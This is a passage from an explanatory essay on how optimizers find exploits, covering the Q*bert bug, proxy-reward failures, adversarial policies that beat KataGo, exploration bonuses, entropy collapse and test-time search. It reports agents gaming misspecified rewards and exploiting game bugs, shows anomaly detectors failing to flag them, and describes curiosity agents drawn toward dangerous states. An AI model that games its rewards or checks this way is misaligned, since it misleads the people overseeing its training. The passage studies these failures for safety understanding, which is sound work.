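After finding an exploit, the algorithm must retain it. In the Q\*bert experiments, the best copy in each round received about 8 percent of the weight in the average, whether it won by one point or by a million. A single success could therefore disappear if the averaged network no longer triggered the bug. But if the share of copies that triggered it doubled each round, it would grow from one in 798 to more than half in nine rounds.

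Local search usually misses exploits that need a long sequence of steps with no reward along the way. If an exploit takes 12 exact moves, each with six options, random play finds it about once in 2.2 billion attempts. If every third correct move earned a few points and the algorithm kept each partial success, it would need fewer than 1,000 attempts on average.

The evolution strategy that found the Q\*bert bug got stuck in Seaquest, a submarine game, where most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues think the algorithm has trouble leaving such a strategy because the strategy is easy to reach and scores much better than random play. This is the kind of local optimum that titotal expects to keep AI systems from reaching distant, harmful strategies. The other cases show that optimizers can still reach an exploit when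 scores rise steadily along the way or when a single lucky change is enough to find it.

### Sudden shifts as agents become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept deliberately flawed rewards fixed and varied the optimizer's capability. They wrote nine proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and for the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained agents of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

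Larger agents generally earned more proxy reward. Their true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and with four of those it fell suddenly at a particular size. In one traffic simulation, the true objective was a short average commute, but the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks merged an automated car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, much the same exploit as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation.

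Proxy reward also jumped at these thresholds, so the smaller agents had been missing a higher-scoring policy. They may have been unable to carry it out, or their training may never have reached it. A developer who studied only the smaller agents and extrapolated a smooth trend would not have predicted the drop.

Comparing agents with a trusted one did not reliably reveal the problem either. Pan and colleagues built detectors that measured how far an agent's actions differed from those of a smaller agent that behaved acceptably. Every detector did little better than chance on at least one task, and some did worse. This fits the earlier result that small changes in an agent's actions can lead to large changes in the outcome.

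Greater capability did not always do harm. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true objective was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored higher on both the proxy and the true objective. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

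Gao and colleagues saw no such effect of policy size, but their policies started from pretrained language models, so their result may not apply to simulated agents like these. The thresholds may also depend on how freely an agent can move away from its starting policy, since a KL penalty prevented serious damage in Laidlaw and colleagues' similar simulations.

### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

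KataGo plays Go far better than any human and, like AlphaGo, combines a neural network with search. It learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on a single V100 graphics chip. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries could query KataGo's network but not see its weights.

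The first adversary took 20.4 chip-days to train, or 0.13 percent of what KataGo's training took. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the protected version, took 2,223 chip-days to train, or 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Both adversaries lost to human amateurs, so they had not learned to play Go well. A Go expert on the research team learned the ring strategy from the game records and won more than 90 percent of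 games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

The adversary needed help to find this exploit, because a random network almost always loses to KataGo and would rarely win a game to learn from. Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early, weaker version of KataGo without search, then moved to stronger versions and more search as it improved. The easier opponents provided intermediate rewards that the full task lacked.

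The table shows what happened when KataGo searched more or received defensive training. A visit is roughly one position examined during the search for a move. The results up to May 2023 are from Wang and colleagues, and the later ones are from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024).

| Version of KataGo | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
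| 2022, no defensive training | Original ring strategy | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defensive training | Original ring strategy | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, some defensive training | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, some defensive training | Retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, more defensive training | New strategy without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more defensive training | Retrained ring strategy | 65,536 | 56% |
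| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Last adversary from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | New adversary | 512 | 81% |

KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but it still lost 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits per move. That much search takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The search relies on the same network to judge positions, so it may have to look ahead almost to the capture before it detects the danger.

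To defend against the adversary, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. The May 2023 version won all 50 games against the original adversary with only 32 visits per move. But after another 1,155 chip-days of training, the adversary was winning again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough defense, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary beat it with less than 5 percent as much training as KataGo had received. The new adversary's strategy became less effective when KataGo searched more. Replacing KataGo's network with a transformer did not remove the weakness either.

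Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because KataGo plays only opponents that share its blind spots, so neither side gains from building or attacking these rings. KataGo was public for about three years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness in that time. This partly supports the skeptic in the LessWrong debate, since KataGo's planning did not steer toward its own errors. It also supports the defender's demand for robustness, because a separate optimizer found the errors with a fraction of KataGo's training.

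### Why lists of exploits give no rate

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments that went as planned, so the 90 submissions could have come from a thousand experiments or a million. They also say that flawed scores are probably the most common cause of surprises in their field, but such surprises could still be rare.

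Exploits can also go unreported. Researchers often fix a bug and rerun the experiment without publishing what happened, and they may never notice an exploit that looks like ordinary success.

Studies that report how many attempts they made are more informative. In the main results from Chrabaszcz and colleagues, which cover eight games with three runs each, only one of the 24 runs had an average score high enough to include the million-point Q\*bert bug. The other runs may have contained smaller exploits. Pan and colleagues found that five of their nine proxies were harmful, but they had deliberately designed all nine to be flawed. The Go researchers' win rates measure how often KataGo loses to an opponent trained to beat it, not how often it fails in normal play.

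To estimate how often agents find exploits, researchers would have to choose tasks and write their best scoring rules in advance, then inspect every trained agent, including those with unremarkable scores. They would also need many runs, because even if 30 independent runs produced no exploits, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10 percent.

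## Exploration bonuses that send agents to untested states

Local search misses many good solutions and exploits because nothing rewards the steps that lead to them. The standard test of this weakness is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to earn the first points a player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, and climb up to a key. DQN, which mostly repeated the actions that looked best and occasionally acted at random, scored 0 after 200 million frames because it had no success to learn from.

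Designers respond with an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for visiting states the agent has rarely seen or predicts badly. The bonus counteracts a KL penalty, which keeps the agent close to familiar behavior. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million action with a reward of 1, the best policy under a KL penalty with β at 0.1 took the action 2 percent of the time. A novelty bonus of 0.5 for that action would raise this to 77 percent.

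### Counting visits

The simplest bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits to a state. A state visited once gets a bonus of 1, and a state visited 100 times gets 0.1. The bonus uses a square root because the uncertainty in an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. An agent that adds this bonus to its estimates treats each option as about as good as it could plausibly be, an approach called optimism under uncertainty.

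Suppose an agent has opened one door 100 times for an average reward of 0.5, and another door four times for an average of 0.2. With the bonus, the first door is worth 0.6 and the second 0.7, so the agent tries the second. If the average is still 0.2 after three more tries, the second door's value drops to 0.58 and the agent goes back to the first.

A bonus can also lead an agent across a valley of lower reward like the one titotal describes. Suppose ten states lie between the agent and a higher peak, and passing through each lowers its reward by 0.05 points. If each state gives a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to that state, the bonus exceeds the loss for about the first 400 crossings, so the agent has many chances to find the peak.

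In a video game, almost every screen differs slightly from all earlier ones, so plain counts are nearly always zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with a pseudo-count. A statistical model gives the current screen a probability p, learns from that screen, and then gives it a new probability p′. The pseudo-count is

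N̂ = p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p).

If one more sighting of a screen raises its probability from 2 to 3 percent, the screen is still fairly new, and N̂ is about 2. If the probability only rises to 2.01 percent, N̂ is about 196. With a bonus based on N̂, an agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* within 50 million frames.

### Curiosity and remembered starting points

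*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) rewarded an agent for failing to predict the results of its actions. One network learned to summarize screens by predicting which action the agent had taken between one and the next. Nothing in this training pushed the summaries to include things the agent could not affect, such as leaves moving in the wind. A second network predicted the next summary, and its squared error was the bonus.

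In a maze with a reward only at the goal, 270 steps away, agents with a curiosity bonus always succeeded, while agents without it never did. At 350 steps, two-thirds of the runs with the bonus succeeded, but the researchers ran each method only three times. With no game reward at all, an agent with the bonus crossed more than 30 percent of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It learned to dodge enemies, probably because dying limited it to parts of the game it already knew. It then got stuck at a pit that takes 15 to 20 exact key presses to cross, so the bonus had moved the local optimum further away but had not removed it.

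Random network distillation (RND) uses a simpler prediction problem. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) fed each screen to a network with fixed random weights and trained a second network to reproduce its output. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar screens, so its error serves as the bonus. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, but it rarely finished the level, which requires saving two keys for the last doors instead of using them on easier ones. They conclude that the method explores the consequences of short-term decisions but not long-term plans.

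Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, attribute such failures to two problems. An agent may forget how to reach a promising area, or its own random actions may stop it from getting back there. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the states it has reached, grouping similar ones together. It picks one, restores the simulator to that state, explores from there with random actions, and adds anything new to the archive. A second phase trains a policy to reproduce the best routes reliably. Because Go-Explore can resume from any archived state, it searches much less locally than a hill climber, which keeps only its current solution.

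The table compares average scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, except for the pseudo-count figure, which comes from the best run.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| DQN with occasional random actions | 0 |
| PPO (proximal policy optimization), no bonus | 2,497 |
| PPO, bonus for failing to predict the next screen | 400 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Pseudo-counts | 6,600 |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 |
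| Go-Explore, told which game features matter | 1,731,645 |

The methods used different amounts of training and different underlying agents, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses on the same agent and found that pseudo-counts did as well as newer methods, at about 5,000 points. For RND, it used only the bonus and left out the other techniques that had helped the original agent.

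Go-Explore also did better in a simulated task where a robot arm had to put an object on a shelf. PPO never earned a reward in a billion frames. Neither did an agent with a count-based bonus, although it trained for 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore spent exploring. After its second phase, Go-Explore succeeded in 99 percent of trials.

### The noisy television

Novelty is a proxy for learning something useful, and agents can exploit it. In a well-known thought experiment, an agent rewarded for prediction error finds a television showing static and keeps watching because it can never predict the next image. Coin tosses would also keep earning the bonus, since even a perfect model of a fair coin, which predicts heads with a probability of one half, has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss.

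A second paper, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), put such a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some long runs eventually reached the goal consistently. Pathak and colleagues' features had ignored static that covered 40 percent of the screen, but they did not solve this version of the problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that those features ignore noise the agent can't influence, but a remote control lets the agent cause the noise.

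The same problem arose without a television in the version of *Montezuma's Revenge* used to test RND, which sometimes repeated the player's last action at random. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next screen learned to move back and forth across a doorway, where it could not tell which room it would be in next. This explains why it scored only 400, far below an agent with no bonus.

RND avoids this trap because its prediction target has no randomness, but noise can still produce unfamiliar screens. In a small grid world with a noisy room, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that an RND agent spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a specified goal. The RND agent kept doing this even after finding the goal. The noise lowered success by about 11 percent for the RND agent and 8 percent for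 the other agent.

Another side effect, which matters more for safety, is that exploration bonuses can draw agents toward danger. Once the RND agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states stayed novel because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The agent also had little to lose by dying, because the researchers let it count the bonuses it would earn after a game over. It lost only the time needed to play back to new areas. In titotal's valley, by contrast, a system that people delete cannot try again.

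### Entropy collapse in language models

A pretrained language model can answer a question in many ways, and reinforcement learning tends to reduce this variety. Researchers measure it by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p ln p. The entropy is 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when the split is 99 to 1. Training makes successful answers more likely, so the model samples fewer alternatives and has fewer chances to find a better one. This feedback loop can end in entropy collapse, where the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

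*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReLaX*, saw a rapid drop within 50 steps under GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also cite a fitted relationship between performance R and entropy H,

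R = −a × exp(H) + b.

If this relationship holds, performance can rise no higher than b − a, the value it reaches when entropy hits zero.

GRPO also learns nothing from a question if every sampled answer is wrong, because no answer beats the average. If a model has a 1 percent chance of answering correctly, all eight answers in a sample of eight will be wrong about 92 percent of the time. Small losses of variety at each step add up over long tasks. An agent that takes an alternative action at 10 percent of steps will try at least one alternative in 88 percent of 20-step tasks. If it takes one at only 1 percent of steps, it will do so in 18 percent of those tasks.

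Adding an entropy bonus to the reward makes a model's outputs more varied, but the extra variety may be useless. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) shows that such a bonus can push a model toward choosing all tokens with equal probability, and that the risk grows with the length of the answer. For example, if the bonus adds a 0.1 percent chance of a nonsensical token at each position, a 50-token answer has a 95 percent chance of containing no such tokens, but a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1 percent chance.

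Newer methods therefore encourage exploration more selectively. *PAEC* (2026) protects entropy only at positions where the choice of token affects the later reasoning. *Long-MDR* (2026) waits until entropy has fallen for some time and the reward has stopped rising. It then returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

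Other methods reward unusual answers. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) averages a model's internal activity over each answer and gives a larger bonus to answers whose activity differs from the rest of the batch. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes bonuses for final answers that have rarely appeared. *CDE* (2025) rewards answers to which the model assigned low probability, but limits the bonus to a fixed fraction of the task reward, so a wrong answer with a reward of zero earns no bonus.

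### New solutions or only more variety

A model can raise its entropy by rewording the same solution, so a better test of exploration is pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Results on this test are mixed.

*Guided-RLVR* (2026) reports that its method had the best or joint-best pass@128 on three math competitions for every combination of model and training algorithm tested. The method's answers also differed more in wording and equations. This suggests that better exploration can widen the range of problems a model solves, though a base model may still be able to solve a problem it misses in 128 attempts.

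*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) found the opposite for an RND bonus added to DAPO, another reinforcement learning method. The bonus raised entropy and the variety of wording, but the model did worse at math than a model trained with DAPO alone. It also fell slightly below the base model on abilities outside the training tasks. The paper's solution is to give the bonus to a separate explorer model, so that the search for novelty doesn't damage the deployed model.

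A bonus also failed to help in a small test of agents that look up information. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compared the problems an agent could solve before and after training. Without a bonus, the agent learned to solve five new problems and lost the ability to solve one, compared with four and three when it got a bonus for new search strategies. The two runs used different amounts of compute, so this is only weak evidence against the bonus.

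Some of the largest reported gains are in average accuracy, which could rise even if the model only solves familiar problems more reliably. ReLaX rewards variety in a model's internal activity, but only for answers that scored above average, and adds a KL penalty when that activity varies too much. On six math tests, its average accuracy was higher than that of the best earlier public method by 4.3 points with one seven-billion-parameter model and 6.3 with another.

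Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, address the lack of correct samples without a novelty bonus. They show the model the correct answer, ask it to reason toward that answer, and train it to reproduce the reasoning without the hint. After ten hours of training, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 82.9 percent on chemistry questions, compared with 73.9 percent under GRPO. In biology, the method mostly saved training time, leading GRPO by 55.1 to 30.5 percent after one hour but only 69.0 to 68.1 after ten.

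On this evidence, countering entropy collapse can make training more effective and sometimes widens the set of problems a model solves. It has not been shown to produce strategies far beyond the base model's, so the earlier dispute about new abilities remains open.

### From the training environment to the world

Most exploration happens where mistakes do little harm. Ecoffet and colleagues note that researchers train in simulators partly because reinforcement learning in the real world raises safety concerns. An unusual wrong answer to a math problem also harms nobody. Exploration in a simulator can improve safety, because developers can fix the bugs an agent finds there before deployment. In one experiment by Burda and colleagues, two curiosity-driven agents kept a game of Pong going so long that they broke the emulator.

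Bonuses also tend to fade as the agent learns. A count-based bonus falls from 1 to 0.01 after 10,000 visits to a state, and RND's errors shrink with practice. The bonus from the noisy television doesn't fade, and the skull-jumping shows that even a fading bonus can dominate an agent's behavior once it has little other reward left to gain.

When mistakes would be serious, designers can turn the bonus into a penalty. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed record of past behavior, often lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions because it cannot test them. In the two-door example, subtracting 1/√N gives the first door a value of 0.4 and the second −0.3, so a cautious agent stays with the first. Yu and colleagues penalize unfamiliar replies by subtracting RND's prediction error. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how reliably such errors detect unfamiliar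 inputs.

Exploration bonuses send agents to untested states in the real world if the training environment is connected to live systems, whether or not the developers know about the connection. They also do this if an agent keeps learning with a bonus after deployment. For example, an agent with web access could earn novelty reward by submitting forms that no earlier agent had submitted, and restarting a simulator would not undo the consequences.

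A policy can also keep exploring after the bonus is gone. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward, then ran it on other levels without further training. On the third level, it traveled an average distance of 319, while an agent trained from scratch on that level for more than three times as long averaged 42. On the second level, which looks quite different from the first, it averaged 32, while an agent trained there for as long as it had trained on the first level averaged 400. The exploratory behavior may therefore carry over only to places that resemble the training environment.

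## Experiments that trade training for search at run time

Exploration bonuses make a system search more widely during training. Developers can also leave a trained network unchanged and give it more computing power each time it acts. This method, called test-time search, uses the extra computation to generate, compare or extend candidate answers or plans. It can make a system search more widely than gradient descent did when it set the weights. How much more widely depends on which candidates the network generates and how well it evaluates them.

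### How Monte Carlo tree search works

AlphaGo and its successors use Monte Carlo tree search. A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games, too many for any computer to compare. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to reduce the search. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, which narrows the search to promising moves. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program can stop following a line of play before the game ends.

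AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned only by playing against itself, uses one network for both jobs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its search as a series of simulations, each with the same steps:

1. From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U. It does the same at the next position, and so on until it reaches one it has not examined.
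2. The network evaluates that position once. It returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win.
3. The program adds the position to its tree. It then works back along the path, adding one to each move's visit count and averaging the new estimate into each move's Q.

Q is the average of the estimates the program has found below a move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the network gave the move and N is its visit count. After the last simulation, the program chooses which move to play, favoring moves with higher visit counts.

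The bonus also grows with the square root of the total number of simulations, so the search eventually returns to moves it has neglected. As a simplified example, suppose U is P × √(total simulations)/(1 + N), one favored move has a P of 0.4 and keeps a Q of 0.5, and untried moves start with a Q of 0. The program first tries a move with a P of 0.1 after about 30 simulations, and a move with a P of 0.001 after about 250,000. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in its training games, so in this case it would never have tried the move with a P of 0.001. That was also too few simulations to cover all 62,500 ways to play the next two turns.

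With unlimited simulations, Monte Carlo tree search converges on optimal play. More computing power therefore widens the search, but slowly, and the trained network sets the order in which the search explores moves. In its 2015 match against the European Go champion, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov.

A weaker network can guide search better than a stronger one. AlphaGo's developers trained a policy network to predict human experts' moves, then improved a copy through reinforcement learning until it won more than 80 percent of games against the original. Yet AlphaGo played better when its search used the original. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Entropy collapse could limit language models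 in the same way.

### What search is worth in games

AlphaGo Zero's final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. A 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75 percent of games. By extrapolation, a 2,130-point gap would mean that the network alone wins about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. This estimate relies on the Elo assumption that strength lies on a single scale, which clearly fails for the adversaries that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs.

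Much of the network's own strength also came from search, because training adjusted it to predict the moves its search had chosen. Without search, it was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion, even though that version ran its search on 176 graphics chips in the comparison.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training and search can replace each other in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied how many positions some of them could search during play. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training compute made up for about a fifteenfold cut in search. Training 100 times as much would therefore cut the search needed for every later move by a factor of about 225, down to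 a minimum of one position. Adding more search eventually brought little further improvement. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyzes some of these data, notes that search during training always covered 64 positions, so the gains from extra search came entirely at run time.

In Hex, a player with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of games. The same thing happens in a toy game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, the first player has the highest number two times out of three. Hex players may therefore work somewhat like best-of-n, picking the best of a pool of strategies whose size depends on their compute. Jones says the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, extra compute gives a player more strategies to pick from but no new way to find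 them.

Noam Brown, who helped build the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, has described a case where search replaced far more training. In talks, he has said that letting a program search for about 20 seconds in a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. One likely reason is that his programs worked out only a rough strategy in advance, for a simplified version of the game, so search could improve it a lot.

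Developers can also move nearly all the search into training. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position from 10 million human games. The 15 billion estimates took about 8,864 days of searching on one processor. The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. The largest version, with 270 million weights, scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without examining any replies. It reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.3 percent of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

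Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that works similarly. The table shows their Elo ratings.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela's value network alone scored close to AlphaZero with search, but adding search still raised each program more than 400 points above its best result without search. The transformer scored 2,299, about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that labeled its training data. These comparisons are rough because the programs' training methods and inputs differed.

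The transformer also had trouble finishing games. When several moves looked certain to win, it might switch from one winning plan to another between turns, and it sometimes drew or lost as a result. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. An amortized player can therefore make good individual choices without following a plan through.

Wide search doesn't make up for a bad evaluation either. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela drew a lost position by building a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated the game an almost certain win, and its rating stayed that high for more than 100 moves.

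### Planning inside a network

Millidge thought that a single pass through a network leaves little room for internal search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether Leela's policy network, which picks a move in one pass, looks ahead. It uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, so simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough to solve them. Each solution includes at least Leela's first move, the opponent's reply and Leela's second move.

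Leela's network keeps separate internal activity for each square of the board. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy that changed its preferred move, then replaced one square's activity in the original run with that square's activity from the altered run. For the square where Leela's second move would land, the average effect in one middle layer was large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, no other square had an average effect large enough to cut it below about 37 percent.

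The researchers also found a component that passes information from the second move's square back to the first move's square. Setting just one of about 1.5 million numbers of the same kind to zero in this component could cut a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to predict the second move. It was right 92 percent of the time, versus 15 percent for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

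Leela therefore uses information about a future move when it chooses its first one, at least in puzzles selected to require looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, as a search would. This version of Leela had learned by imitating the results of tree search, so its look-ahead may be a compressed form of that search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" and concludes that learned priors can override look-ahead. This fits the skeptic's view in the LessWrong debate that trained habits still shape what a planner does.

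In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues found evidence closer to search. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's designers gave it no planning algorithm or model of the game's rules. Its network does three rounds of computation before each step.

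The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the agent first formed a blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

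To test whether the agent relied on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added patterns taken from the probes to the network's activity, so that the network represented the short route as one the agent would not use. The agent then walked the long way in 90 to 99 percent of trials, depending on which layer they changed, and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 percent. Adding random patterns of similar size made the agent take the long route in at most 34 percent of trials.

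When the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting, its plans improved during the wait. As the agent came to form plans during training, it also became able to solve extra levels when given this time to think. A local training method therefore produced a system that searches at run time, though only over routes on an 8-by-8 grid. Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan this way.

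### Longer reasoning, repeated sampling and evolved programs

A language model can extend its search by writing out its reasoning. Bush and colleagues compare how their agent revises its plans with how DeepSeek-R1 corrects itself partway through its reasoning, which it learned to do through reinforcement learning.

Correcting mistakes along the way can take much less computation than starting again. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time, so it solves the whole problem in about 11 percent of attempts. If it can recognize a wrong step and try each step up to three times, it will succeed about 92 percent of the time and write about 12 steps on average. Reaching the same success rate with independent full attempts would take about 23 attempts, or 230 steps. This reduction depends on the model recognizing its own wrong steps, as a value network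 does in Go.

Repeated sampling works without such judgments during the attempt, but a fixed model can run out of new solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, on 48 very hard math problems. Each run solved six, and together they solved eight. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used 32 runs of GPT-5 on the wider set of problems and concluded that 100 more attempts would not solve many more. The 70% ceiling applied only to the models of the time, and newer models have since passed it.

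Evolutionary program search can go further from a model's usual output because it keeps partial progress. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. It runs and automatically scores each new version, then returns the best ones to the models to change further. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 requires.

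Suppose a better program needs ten changes, and the model proposes each one once in 100 tries. The chance of getting all ten in one draw is 10⁻²⁰. If each change raises the score, a search that keeps every improvement needs about 1,000 tries. The optimization pressure, meaning how improbable the selected outcome was under the starting distribution, is about 46 nats. Keeping the best of 1,000 independent draws gives a KL divergence of only about 6 nats. A sequence of ordinary proposals can therefore produce a program that the model would almost never write in one attempt.

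### Attempts on 68 open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives unusually complete figures for the cost and results of search. Thomas Bloom, who catalogs the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were difficult, significant and still open in August 2026. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The only model to solve any was a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved two at an overall cost of roughly $10,000 per solution.

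Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups, which brought total spending above $220,000. Astra solved five problems in all. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports the attempts shown in the table.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
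| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

The extra spending therefore achieved little. Astra had already solved one of the three additional problems, number 1, during the original run, but that solution did not count because it cost $405.

Success depended mostly on the problem. Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the probability of six successes in six attempts at one problem would be about one in seven million. On the 56 unsolved problems, the average chance per attempt is probably below 2 percent. Astra could still solve some of them with more attempts, since a problem with a 20 percent chance of success per attempt would remain unsolved after three attempts about half the time.

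Astra's search was thus still tied to what the model tended to propose, but its proposals varied. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, and three among the four proofs of problem 126. Some results contradicted what experts expected. In problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of infinite graph always exists, and Astra proved that sometimes no such graph exists. The argument is elementary, though, and Adamczewski and Bloom caution that solutions to open problems often combine known ideas in a new way. Mathematicians have not yet studied these five results closely enough to say how original they are.

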